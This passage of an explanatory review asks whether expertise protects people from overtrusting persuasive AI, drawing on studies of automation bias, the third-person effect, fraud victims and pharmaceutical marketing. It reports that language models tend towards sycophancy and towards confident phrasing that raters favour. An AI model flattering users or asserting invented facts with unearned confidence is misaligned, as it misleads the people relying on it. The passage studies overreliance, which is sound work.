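# Does technical expertise protect people from overtrusting persuasive AI systems?

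## What overtrust is, and how expertise might prevent it

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting an AI system to do more than it can. Researchers first studied overtrust in older machines, mainly the automated aids that pilots and clinicians had long used. The problem now concerns almost anyone who uses a chatbot. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions on nearly any subject in fluent prose that reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

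Many people think, plausibly, that technical expertise protects against overtrust. A radiologist should notice a bad reading of a scan, and an engineer who knows that language models make things up should be slower to believe one. But this view combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false, and separating them requires a few definitions.

### Trust, reliance and discrimination

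Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from earlier work on automation and illustrates it with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject one suggestion. Attitude and behaviour are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

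Overtrust is an attitude. Researchers can measure the corresponding behaviour, overreliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite, rejecting AI output when it is right. Schemmer and colleagues define overreliance more strictly, counting only cases in which a person first had the right answer and then gave it up for the AI's wrong one. This definition has some merit, because the AI did not mislead someone who would have been wrong anyway. But it leaves out people who had no answer to begin with and accepted the AI's wrong one.

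Avoiding both errors requires discrimination, the ability to tell right AI output from wrong and to act on the difference. A nurse who suspects that the dose on the screen is wrong but gives it anyway has not discriminated in this sense.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Well-calibrated people who say they are 80% sure turn out to be right about 80% of the time. This bears on reliance because confidence helps to settle whom to believe when person and machine disagree. Somebody with too much confidence will throw away good advice, and somebody with too little will give up correct answers. (Writers on automation also speak of "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the machine's abilities. That is a different comparison.)

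### One hundred recommendations

Suppose an AI system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Person A accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. Person B is more sceptical of all recommendations, and accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Person C accepts 90% of the right ones but only 30% of the wrong ones.

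| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Person B | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Person C | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Following everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

B overrelies less than A, accepting 10 wrong recommendations where A accepts 14, but B makes 12 more mistakes overall. B's extra scepticism prevents four bad decisions and turns sixteen good ones into mistakes. An experimenter who gave people only wrong advice would miss those sixteen and conclude that B is better protected, so less overreliance alone does not prove protection. Only C makes fewer mistakes than the machine.

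If *h* is the share of right recommendations that a person accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones, the number of correct decisions is 80*h* + 20(1 − *f*). To beat the machine's 80, a person must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones, which means 1 − *f* > 4(1 − *h*). Each percentage point of right recommendations rejected must therefore be offset by more than four points of wrong ones rejected. Anyone who rejects 25% or more of the right recommendations cannot beat this machine even by catching all its errors, and that includes B, who rejects 30%.

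Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people making yes-or-no decisions should expect to do no better than the AI alone if they cannot tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones. This holds however often they follow the AI, provided it is right more than half the time. A more accurate AI also leaves less room for improvement. If it is right 99 times in 100, a person who catches the one error but also rejects one right recommendation does no better than the AI alone.

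*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measures discrimination and general wariness separately, using signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise. The first measure is d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve; a higher d′ means better discrimination. The second is c = −½[z(*h*) + z(*f*)], which is negative for people who lean towards accepting advice and positive for people who lean towards rejecting it. In the example, d′ is about 0.76 for A, 0.52 for B and 1.81 for C. B is more distrustful than A across the board, so B's c is higher (−0.26 against −0.90), but B's discrimination is if anything slightly worse.

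The example assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful, but often they are not. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives the case of community health workers. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors, but one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. If accepting a bad recommendation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, B does better than A. General distrust can therefore be a sensible policy where errors are dangerous. But it requires no skill in spotting errors, and C does better than B however harmful each kind of mistake is.

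### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. It produces two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong suggestion, as when a doctor withholds a suitable drug because of a false alert. They make an omission error when they miss something because the machine did not flag it, as when a doctor signs a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error from an experiment.

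The 100 recommendations don't cover omission, because every case comes with a recommendation. Omission may well be the harder error for an expert to avoid. An expert can see a wrong suggestion and disagree with it, but a missing alert gives no cue that anything needs checking.

### Why AI output persuades when nobody intends it to

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, but a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer as well as a right one, so wrong answers may not come with visibly bad reasons. Schemmer and colleagues note that people sometimes take an explanation as a general sign of competence, whatever it contains. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found no detectable difference between right and wrong advice in how explanations affected people's willingness to follow it. This may be partly because people judge explanations by the wrong features. *AI, Take the Wheel*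 (2026) reports that the features of an explanation that win trust differ from those that predict a correct answer.

The style of a model's answers can also encourage overtrust. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point to citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, which readers associate with experts but which a model can attach to an invented fact. They trace some of this to training, in which developers adjust models to suit human raters, who often prefer a confident answer whether or not it is correct. Models also tend towards sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Expertise doesn't obviously protect against this, since a specialist who puts a mistaken hunch to a chatbot may get it back with supporting arguments.

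*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says fluent, assured language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

A chatbot answers in seconds, but checking the answer can take an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who lack the time and attention their task demands will accept the model's output without verifying it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) also cites evidence that people answering medical questions checked fewer facts when they had access to AI.

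According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, especially if they are handling several tasks at once at the end of a shift. A system's good record is a good reason to rely on it, and in the example above, following every recommendation gives better results than either A or B achieves. But the same record also removes the motive for the checking that would have made someone like C.

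### Three things called technical expertise

"Technical expertise" can mean domain expertise, knowledge of AI, or practice with a particular tool. Someone can have one kind without another. For example, a dermatologist with twenty years of experience may know nothing about neural networks.

Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the subject of the decision, such as radiology or programming. It could protect people most directly by letting them check the answer. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises research showing that experts working in their own field recognise meaningful patterns quickly and accurately, without step-by-step analysis. But quick recognition can also lead them to check less if a wrong suggestion looks like a familiar case, and confidence in their own judgement can lead them to reject good advice. *The Differential Effects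 of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reads earlier studies as showing that experts tend to underrely and novices to overrely, which would make the typical expert a Person B. But when Berger and colleagues sorted people by their accuracy without AI, they found no systematic difference between high and low performers in either discrimination or general wariness.

AI knowledge, also called AI literacy, is an understanding of how AI systems work and fail. Researchers measure it with a test or by asking people to rate themselves, and the two methods can give different results. It could protect people from overtrust by helping them anticipate errors, such as invented references or mistakes on images unlike those in the training data.

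However, AI knowledge cannot simply replace domain expertise. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn, from random errors, which have none, and they hold that nobody can pick out random errors. That seems right for a person who judges the answer only from what they know about the machine. Someone who knows that chatbots invent references, for example, can't tell from that alone whether a particular reference is invented. But the claim seems too strong for a person who can work out the answer independently, and who may catch a random error as easily as a predictable one.

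AI knowledge could also backfire. People who understand how such systems fail may assume that they would notice a failure, and so check less. Or they may become suspicious of everything and end up like B. The older literature is divided on whether warnings help at all. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias affects naive and expert users alike and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. That conclusion was probably too sweeping, since *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulation study in which people did better than a control group when they had heard about automation bias and the experimenters encouraged them to verify the system.

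Practice with a particular tool lets people see its errors for themselves. A programmer who has used one code assistant for a year may know which jobs it does badly. But people learn only from the errors they discover. Practice backfires when a long run of correct answers teaches them that checking is a waste of time. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, the failure to keep monitoring a machine while busy with other things. An update may also change the tool, leaving users with expectations based on the old version.

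### What a good test needs

To show whether expertise protects people, a study must give them both correct and wrong advice. B looks better than A if all the advice is wrong, and A and C look identical if all of it is correct.

It also needs an unaided baseline, a record of how the same or similar people do without the AI. Suppose specialists get 90% of cases right alone and students 60%, and wrong advice lowers those scores to 70% and 40%. Both groups drop 20 points, but without a baseline, researchers might see only that the specialists are still far more accurate and credit their expertise with protecting them. Some experimenters obtain the baseline by asking for an answer first, then showing the AI's advice and letting people change their answer. This reveals who switched, but as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people may cling to their first answer, and much real work involves no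 separate first answer. The alternative is a comparison group that never sees the AI.

And people of different expertise must do the same task, or a difference between groups may only reflect how hard their tasks were. The literature is thinnest here. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. Even in a study with proper experts, researchers cannot assign people at random to be radiologists, and specialists differ from students in age, workload and responsibility as well as in knowledge. AI training is easier to test, because researchers can give a course to a randomly chosen half of a group.

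Experimenters often raise the share of wrong advice to collect enough errors to analyse. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, chose their cases so that a model with 86% accuracy was right only half the time. People who see that many errors may become warier than they would at work, where errors are rarer.

Finally, most of these measures assume one recommendation and one decision. Ibrahim and colleagues object that conversations with a language model seldom work that way. Users ask again, reword the question, and keep only part of the answer, and the model may influence them through how it framed the problem several turns earlier. Counting accepted and rejected recommendations therefore works much better for reading a mammogram or answering a multiple-choice question than for drafting a plan with a chatbot.

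## The belief that persuasion works on other people

Most people say they are less influenced by advertising, propaganda and the news than others are. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this belief the third-person effect in his 1983 paper *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*. Experts who think they are hard to fool hold a version of it. If they hold it only because nearly everyone does, their confidence isn't evidence that expertise protects them. But some people are harder to persuade than others, and experts may be among them.

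### Davison's hypothesis

Davison interviewed West German journalists about the influence of the press on foreign policy and asked them how much editorials swayed readers. A common answer, quoted in doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *third person effect*, was that editorials had "little effect on people like you and me" but probably influenced the ordinary reader quite a lot. Davison found no evidence for this claim.

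Monck's *The Third Person Effect* repeats another of Davison's examples, from two American opinion surveys in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitude towards Jews in the United States. Yet in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change.

Davison drew a two-part hypothesis from such cases. The perceptual part is that people in an audience will expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. The behavioural part is that this expectation may lead them to act, so a message can have consequences through people who only expect it to affect someone else. The usual example is support for censorship, as when people who feel safe from gambling adverts want to ban them to protect others.

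There is only weak evidence that believing others are more easily persuaded affects how people behave. In *Another Point of View*, a collection of scholars' responses to a review of the field, Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun point out that the gap between the effects people perceive on themselves and on others correlates with behaviour at only r = .11 to .15, which explains 1 or 2% of the variation. They add that hardly any studies show that the gap causes the behaviour.

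### How large the gap is

Researchers usually ask people to rate a message's effect on themselves and on others, then subtract one rating from the other. An early meta-analysis of 32 studies put the average gap between the ratings at r = .50, which is large by the standards of psychology. About a quarter of the variation in the ratings depended on whether people were judging themselves or somebody else. *Understanding the third-person perception* (2008) later pooled 372 effect sizes from 106 studies and found the gap regardless of how researchers measured it. The size of the gap varied with the message and with who the "others" were. For example, people more readily admit to being moved by a charity appeal than by a cigarette advert.

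Education seems to widen the gap, though the evidence is indirect. In the early meta-analysis, the gap was larger among college students than among other people, perhaps because students think they are smarter than the public. But the gap was also larger in nonrandom samples, and student samples are rarely random, so the difference may come from the sampling.

People who feel knowledgeable sometimes see a larger gap between a message's effect on others and its effect on themselves. *Self-Perceived Knowledge of the O.J. Simpson Trial* reports a nationwide telephone survey from the time of Simpson's murder trial. People who thought they knew more about the legal issues reported a larger gap for a message that seemed neutral, but self-rated knowledge made no difference for one that seemed biased. The survey asked people how much they thought they knew, which may differ a good deal from what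 they did know.

### Why people make an exception for themselves

One explanation is that people deny being influenced by adverts to protect their self-esteem. This fits the finding that the gap between how much people think they are influenced and how much they think others are depends on whether the influence is desirable. The editor's introduction to *Another Point of View* suggests that the third-person effect may be one case of a general tendency for people to rate themselves above their peers, as drivers, doctors and college professors do.

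Another explanation is that people find it easy to picture a vague group like "other people" as gullible. The 2008 meta-analysis found that the gap varied with how vulnerable the others seemed and how much they resembled the person answering. An engineer may therefore report a bigger gap when comparing herself with "the average chatbot user" than with an engineer she works with.

Another explanation, which doesn't require vanity, is that people have different evidence about themselves and about others. McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found in *Behind the third-person effect* that people judge effects on others by a crude theory in which more exposure means more influence, but apply a more complicated theory to themselves. Someone who sees a neighbour buy a heavily advertised car may credit the adverts, but when they buy one themselves, they think of the price and the size of the boot.

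### Cleverness and the bias blind spot

Psychologists have found that people also tend to think they are less prone than others to common biases, such as judging a decision by its outcome. This tendency is called the bias blind spot. It concerns reasoning errors in general, so it applies to persuasion only by analogy. But researchers have tested whether ability reduces it, which is close to asking whether expertise does.

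Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this in 2012. They gave people short descriptions of biases and asked how susceptible they and the average person were to each. They also collected several measures of cognitive ability and thinking style, including self-reported scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on every measure, people who scored higher had a larger blind spot. They were mostly no less biased on the tasks that West and colleagues set them, so they had little basis for their more flattering view of themselves.

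West and colleagues found that more able people were no humbler about their own biases. This does not mean that clever people are more biased, and *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a magazine article for reading the study that way. West and colleagues noted that in most earlier research, more able people had shown less bias.

Later results are mixed. Mandel and colleagues mention a 2015 study in which the blind spot was unrelated to verbal SAT scores and had a small negative correlation with mathematics scores. They then ran two experiments, with 653 and 404 people, using a real test of cognitive ability instead of remembered scores. In both, people with higher scores had a larger blind spot, but the correlation was small (r = .20). Their blind spot was larger in the first experiment because they rated themselves as less biased, and in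 the second because they rated others as more biased.

The second experiment also measured six biases directly. More able people showed less bias on three of them, so some might have had reason to be confident. But the size of a person's blind spot for a bias was generally unrelated to how much of that bias the person showed. The exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality influences how people judge other qualities. People with a larger blind spot for the halo effect showed less of it. Overall, people's reports did not seem to reflect accurate insight into their own resistance to bias.

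Mandel and colleagues suspect that the way the questions are asked partly causes the blind spot. A typical study first tells people that a bias is common, then asks whether the average respondent has it. Saying yes is sensible, but the same information implies much less about any one individual. As this explanation predicts, 74% of people in the first experiment rated others above the midpoint of the bias scale, while about half rated themselves above it. The wording may therefore exaggerate how blind people are to their own biases.

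Professional experience does not seem to stop people from believing that others are more easily influenced than they are. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among their peers but much less in their own work, and doctors have given similar answers about drug companies' marketing.

### When the belief is wrong

People who believe that persuasion affects others more than themselves can be right. Suppose an argument moves the average reader 10 points on a 100-point scale of opinion but moves one well-informed reader only 4. If that reader estimates 4 points for themselves and 10 for most people, the 6-point gap is correct. Another reader who moved 10 points could give the same estimate and be wrong. *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal* (2018) similarly argues that a perceived gap based on reasonably accurate information about oneself and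 others is not an exaggeration and should not count as a bias.

However, not everyone can be right, because the real influence on "me" and the real influence on "others" must average out to the same figure across a whole population. A large average gap in a representative survey therefore shows that some people are wrong, but not which ones, or whether they overestimate effects on others or underestimate effects on themselves. Davison's paper raised the possibility that the gap comes more from the second error. That error is the dangerous one for experts. An engineer may overrate the public's gullibility and still be careful, but she may see no need for care if she underrates her own.

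To test whether people judge the effects of persuasion correctly, researchers have to measure influence as well as beliefs about it, and few have. Patrick Meirick's *Another Point of View* describes a 2018 experiment by S. Chung and colleagues that did so for opinion polls. They recorded people's views before and after showing them poll results, and asked how far the results had moved them and others. People who had moved towards the majority thought that others had moved further that way, when others had moved less. People who had moved away from the majority made the same mistake in the other direction. Both groups overestimated the effect on others and underestimated the effect on themselves. Because people were sorted by how they had moved, each group was likely to have moved further in its own direction than the average person, but the people in it still believed the opposite.

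People who think they are less susceptible to false news than others are right more often than chance, but not by much. *Why we should rethink the third-person effect* (Lyons, 2022) used three nationally representative American surveys, with 10,004 respondents, to compare people's beliefs about their susceptibility with behavioural measures of it. Of those who thought they were less susceptible than others, 62 to 68% were less susceptible than average. If about half of all people are less susceptible than average, picking people at random would give about 50%.

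Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, asked 8,285 Americans to judge the accuracy of news headlines and to rank their own ability to tell real news from false. About 90% placed themselves above average. Three in four ranked themselves too high, and the average error across the sample was 22 percentiles. The worst-performing quarter put themselves at about the 63rd percentile, while the best quarter underrated themselves, at about the 74th. Self-rating and performance correlated at no more than .10, so people's confidence was almost useless as a guide to their skill.

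People who knew more about politics were less overconfident, and overconfidence was associated with riskier behaviour. In one of the surveys, 6.5% of the sample visited any false news sites, and the most overconfident people were about 6 percentage points more likely to do so than the least overconfident. Lyons and colleagues suggest that people who assume they have mastered a task feel little need for precautions, but they acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation. Recognising a false headline is also a narrower skill than resisting a good argument.

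### Misinformation written by AI

In *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, Fu and Li (2026) collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that respondents recognised that it easily influenced them too. This goes against the third-person effect, the classic pattern in which people believe persuasion works on others but make an exception for themselves. People who perceived stronger effects on themselves and on others were more inclined towards corrective action, but not towards restrictions.

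*Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study of people in three countries, found, however, that participants accepted that AI-generated content could affect them but still thought others were more vulnerable. Neither this result nor the previous one shows how much AI content influences anyone, because a questionnaire about perceived influence records only what people believe. Respondents who call themselves easily swayed may be right, or their caution may make them unusually hard to sway.

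Fu and Li considered AI literacy among the factors that might shape these perceptions. For *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (January 2026), Chen and Chiu showed 497 people in Taiwan false health messages in the style of the messaging app LINE. People had written some of the messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had written the others, with details such as an invented Harvard report. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher reported a larger gap between the messages' effect on others and on themselves. Each additional standard deviation of AI literacy was associated with a gap .22 standard deviations larger (β = .22). Confidence in one's ability to verify information had a similar association with the gap (β = .24).

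The same participants were right only 53.2% of the time when they had to identify messages as AI-generated or human-written, barely better than guessing. AI-literate people are therefore unlikely to have had a large advantage at the task. The result casts doubt on people's skill at spotting AI text, but it doesn't show that the messages persuaded them, since someone who can't tell who wrote a message may still know that lemon water does not prevent cancer. The link with AI literacy may also partly reflect temperament, because people who rate themselves highly on one thing tend to do so on another.

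In a second stage, Chen and Chiu randomly assigned 378 people to a control group or to one of three short lessons: how AI works, how to check facts, or how to recognise emotional manipulation. All three lessons narrowed the gap, by between 0.38 and 0.52 points on seven-point ratings, and their effects did not differ significantly. Teaching people about AI narrowed the gap even though people who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to have wider gaps. Practice may have shown people how hard the task was, since people who found it harder in the first stage reported smaller gaps. But the lesson on manipulation made the task feel much easier and narrowed the gap at least as much as the others, so perceived difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

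To find out whether AI knowledge changes influence itself, researchers have to expose people to persuasion and observe what they do. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested training in which people played the part of a language model as it learns. Participants then faced AI persuasion in several scenarios, including a donation request and a hotel recommendation. Training reduced the odds of successful persuasion by 42%, a result that only just reached statistical significance (p = .045). If the AI would otherwise have persuaded half the people, that reduction would lower the share to about 37%. In the hotel scenario, trained participants rated the AI as more ethical than untrained ones did, so a general dislike of AI probably does not explain their resistance.

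## Experts as targets of fraud and marketing

Swindlers and sales representatives were persuading people, including experts, long before chatbots existed. Verified losses and prescription records show how those people acted, which is better evidence than their own beliefs about how easily they are swayed. But persuaders seek out people with money to invest or prescriptions to write, who also tend to know more than average. A knowledgeable group may therefore be persuaded more often only because it hears more pitches.

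### Fraud victims who knew about investing

The best-known evidence that financial knowledge fails to protect people from fraud is the NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006). NASD was then the US securities industry's self-regulator. Researchers telephoned 165 victims of investment or lottery fraud, each confirmed to have lost at least $1,000, and compared them with 150 randomly chosen non-victims over 45. Everyone answered eight questions about finance, such as whether mutual funds guarantee a return (they don't) and what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise (they fall).

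The researchers expected the victims of investment fraud to know less than the non-victims. Instead the victims got 57.75% of the answers right and the non-victims 41.00%. Victims of lottery fraud scored only 31.53%. (The report also gives the investment victims' lead over non-victims as almost 27 points, but these scores put it at under 17.)

The groups differed in more than knowledge. About 69% of the investment victims had a college degree, compared with 37% of non-victims, and fewer victims had low incomes. Victims were also more likely to have attended a free investment seminar, and somewhat more likely to read material from sales agents they didn't know. They were more willing to talk to the researchers, too. Half of them refused to take the survey, compared with 78% of non-victims. People who have savings and listen to strangers will hear more fraudulent offers, regardless of how much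 they know about investing.

The researchers tried to allow for this by picking out 73 "likely active investors" among the non-victims. This group scored 48.29%, still below the victims' score, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .059). But people qualified by meeting two of five conditions, which included having a degree and an income above $75,000, so a well-paid graduate who had never bought a share could count as an active investor.

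Knowledge could protect people from fraud even though victims know more than non-victims. In an invented example, swindlers approach 600 of 1,000 knowledgeable people but only 200 of 1,000 others, because the others have less money. If 10% of the knowledgeable people they approach fall for the pitch and 20% of the others do, there are 60 knowledgeable victims and 40 others. Most victims are knowledgeable, although knowledge halves the risk for anyone who hears the pitch.

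Knowledge might still do harm through a tactic the NASD researchers call the "expert snare", in which the con artist praises the victim's expertise and the victim then avoids asking hard questions for fear of looking ignorant. But the researchers thought a more plausible explanation was that knowing about investments is different from knowing about persuasion. Knowing how bonds work, for example, does not help anyone recognise a false deadline. In 128 transcripts of fraudulent sales calls to undercover investigators, they counted 1,103 uses of persuasion tactics, or 8.6 per call. The most common were dangling the prospect of riches and making the offer seem scarce.

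### Allowing for the number of pitches

Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola tested the exposure explanation in a chapter of Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus's *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World* (2017). They analysed survey answers from 1,573 Americans aged 40 and over, about 10% of whom had been victims of investment fraud. Each additional correct answer on a financial quiz was associated with 40% higher odds of being a victim, but this fell to 19% after they adjusted for how many kinds of fraudulent investment each person had heard pitched. A college degree was associated with 42% higher odds when they adjusted only for demographic factors, but with no difference once they included the other measures and the pitches. Graduates had heard roughly a third more kinds of pitch than other people of similar age, sex and income.

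The remaining 19% was statistically significant, so exposure as Kieffer and Mottola measured it does not explain everything. But they counted kinds of fraud, not pitches, so someone who had sat through ten pitches for oil wells counted the same as someone who had hung up on one. They suggest that financial knowledge may make people overconfident, though they did not test this. Knowledge of fraud had the opposite association with victimization. People who found typical fraudulent claims appealing, such as a minimum return of 50% a year, were slightly more likely to be victims.

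Appetite for risk and money could also explain some of the difference. In *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (2020), Deliema, Shadel and colleagues surveyed 214 victims and compared them with 813 other investors, a better comparison group than the general public. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports from a similar comparison that 60% of victims considered acquiring money one of life's most important achievements, compared with 41% of general investors.

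Financially literate people may also invest in ways that bring them into contact with more sellers. In *Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (2025), Rand, McCrae and Martin found that, compared with overconfident investors, literate investors traded more often, held more of their money in stocks and were less inclined to run background checks on investment professionals. Earlier research had linked frequent trading and a lack of checks to fraud victims. But Rand and colleagues measured only these shared traits, so their findings don't show that literate investors are defrauded more often.

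### The British interviews

*The psychology of scams* (2009) is the usual British source for the claim that knowledge makes people more vulnerable to scams. Psychologists at the University of Exeter wrote it for the Office of Fair Trading, the British consumer regulator. They concluded that scam victims often know more than average about the scam's subject, and argued that people who feel competent in an area become overconfident and overlook warning signs.

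Their evidence for this was weak. It came from interviews with 25 people who had lost money, some of whom mentioned relevant experience. One had worked for years in the industry involved in a fraudulent investment, and another had dealt with London stockbrokers and assumed the scammer was no different. The researchers didn't interview a comparable group who had turned down the same offers, so they had no average to compare the victims' knowledge with. They did compare victims with non-victims in two questionnaire studies, but neither included a scale for background knowledge.

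The Exeter researchers also cited a 2007 study by Shadel and Schweitzer-Pak as confirmation, but Doug Shadel had worked on the NASD study too. The Stanford Center on Longevity lists a survey of 80 investment fraud victims and 160 non-victims that had the same result, and its abstract is almost identical to the NASD report's. Counting these as independent findings would be unwise.

In the questionnaires, victims reported putting more mental effort into understanding scams than non-victims did. The researchers suggest that victims get drawn in, while many non-victims throw scams away after a glance. If so, much of the protection may come from not engaging at all. Someone who knows the subject could be more tempted to read on and judge the offer on its merits, although the questionnaires did not test this.

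### Studies in which knowledge protected

Several later studies contradict the idea that financial knowledge makes people easier to defraud. ThinkAdvisor's *Why Some Consumers Are More Vulnerable to Financial Scams* (2021) describes a survey of 1,408 Americans and Canadians whom scammers had targeted. Of these, 47% did not engage, 30% engaged but lost nothing, and 23% lost money. Those who lost money tended to have low financial literacy. Because everyone in the sample had encountered a scam, the exposure objection applies less to this survey than to the NASD study. However, the survey covered many kinds of scam, and online purchase scams caught the most people.

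In *Financial literacy and fraud vulnerability in digital finance*, Ibrushi, Palacios Diaz and Wang (2026) used a 2024 American survey and found that people with higher financial literacy were less likely to have experienced fraud and more aware of attempted scams. This link to less fraud was strongest among highly literate people and cryptocurrency investors. Surveys like this depend on people recognising and admitting that they were cheated. When the NASD researchers questioned their verified victims, only 20 to 60% admitted being defrauded, depending on the wording. If literate people are better at recognising fraud afterwards, such a survey would understate how much literacy protects them.

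*Financial literacy and fraud detection* (Engels, Kumar and Philip, 2020) found that people whose financial knowledge was one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to detect fraud. Greater use of financial products did not explain the result. But as Rand and colleagues point out, the fraud studied was unauthorised access to accounts. People can detect this by noticing a strange payment on a bank statement, without having to resist a persuasive stranger.

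There is clearer evidence that knowing about scams helps protect people from them. The FINRA Foundation found that people who had not previously heard of a particular scam were at higher risk across most scam types. People who already know about a scam may also be more careful in other ways, so the best evidence comes from an experiment that taught only some participants about scams.

In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no lesson. The lesson explained five fraud tactics, including promises of huge returns and false urgency. Participants then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and a legitimate one.

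| | Fraudulent offers | Legitimate offer |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.41 | 5.14 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 |
| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 |

People who didn't get the lesson slightly preferred the fraudulent offers to the legitimate one. The lesson made people a little warier of the legitimate offer but much warier of the fraudulent ones, so it helped them tell the two apart as well as making them somewhat more distrustful in general.

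The effect had almost vanished six months later, except among people who had received a reminder after three months. They rated the fraudulent offers 5.2, compared with 5.8 in the control group, and rated legitimate offers about the same as everyone else. Nearly all of this benefit occurred among the more financially literate two-thirds of the sample. General financial knowledge may therefore help people use a warning about persuasion, even if it does not replace one. However, the participants risked no money, and after six months even those who had received the reminder preferred the fraudulent offers to the legitimate ones.

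### Doctors and drug companies

Doctors have far more expertise in medicines than most investors have in finance, and drug companies spend heavily on persuading them. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed 117 first- and second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at one American university hospital programme, and 105 replied. Of those, 61% said promotion did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were unaffected.

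Here too, some of the doctors who made an exception for themselves may have been right, even though the pattern looks like the third-person effect. If promotion influences four doctors out of ten, the other six are correct when they say it doesn't affect them, and all ten are correct when they say it affects other doctors.

The residents' behaviour gives some reason to doubt how well their principles guided them. All 13 who considered free conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them, and all 18 who objected to free pens had accepted pens. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, 86% of the residents had received little or no teaching in medical school about the ethics of dealing with drug companies. Like the investors who understood bonds but not sales tactics, the residents were experts in medicine but not in marketing.

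DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) compared meals sponsored by drug companies with doctors' actual prescriptions under Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries*. The analysis covered 279,669 doctors, according to MDedge's *One meal increases odds of doctors prescribing drugs*, and the single meals cost less than $20.

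Doctors who had accepted one meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who had accepted none, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs*. Their odds of choosing the promoted drug were 1.18 times as high for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 times for olmesartan and 1.70 times for nebivolol (both blood pressure drugs), and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed relatively more of the promoted drugs.

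The largest of these ratios may reflect only a small absolute increase. If doctors who received no meal chose desvenlafaxine for 2% of the relevant prescriptions, an odds ratio of 2.18 would raise the share to only about 4%. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* (England and Daud, 2016) also describes the absolute increase as relatively small.

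DeJong and colleagues warn that the association they found need not mean that the meals caused the prescriptions. Doctors who already liked a drug may have been more willing to attend a lunch about it, and companies may have invited doctors who were likely to prescribe it. Doctors who liked the drug might also have attended more often, so the link between the number of meals and prescribing does not settle the question. The researchers did not ask these doctors whether they felt influenced, so the study cannot show that the residents in the earlier survey were deceiving themselves. It also cannot show whether medical expertise reduces the effect of marketing, because it did not compare doctors with people who know less about medicine. But if the meals did influence prescribing, medical expertise did not fully protect doctors from that influence.

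### Estate agents and the list price

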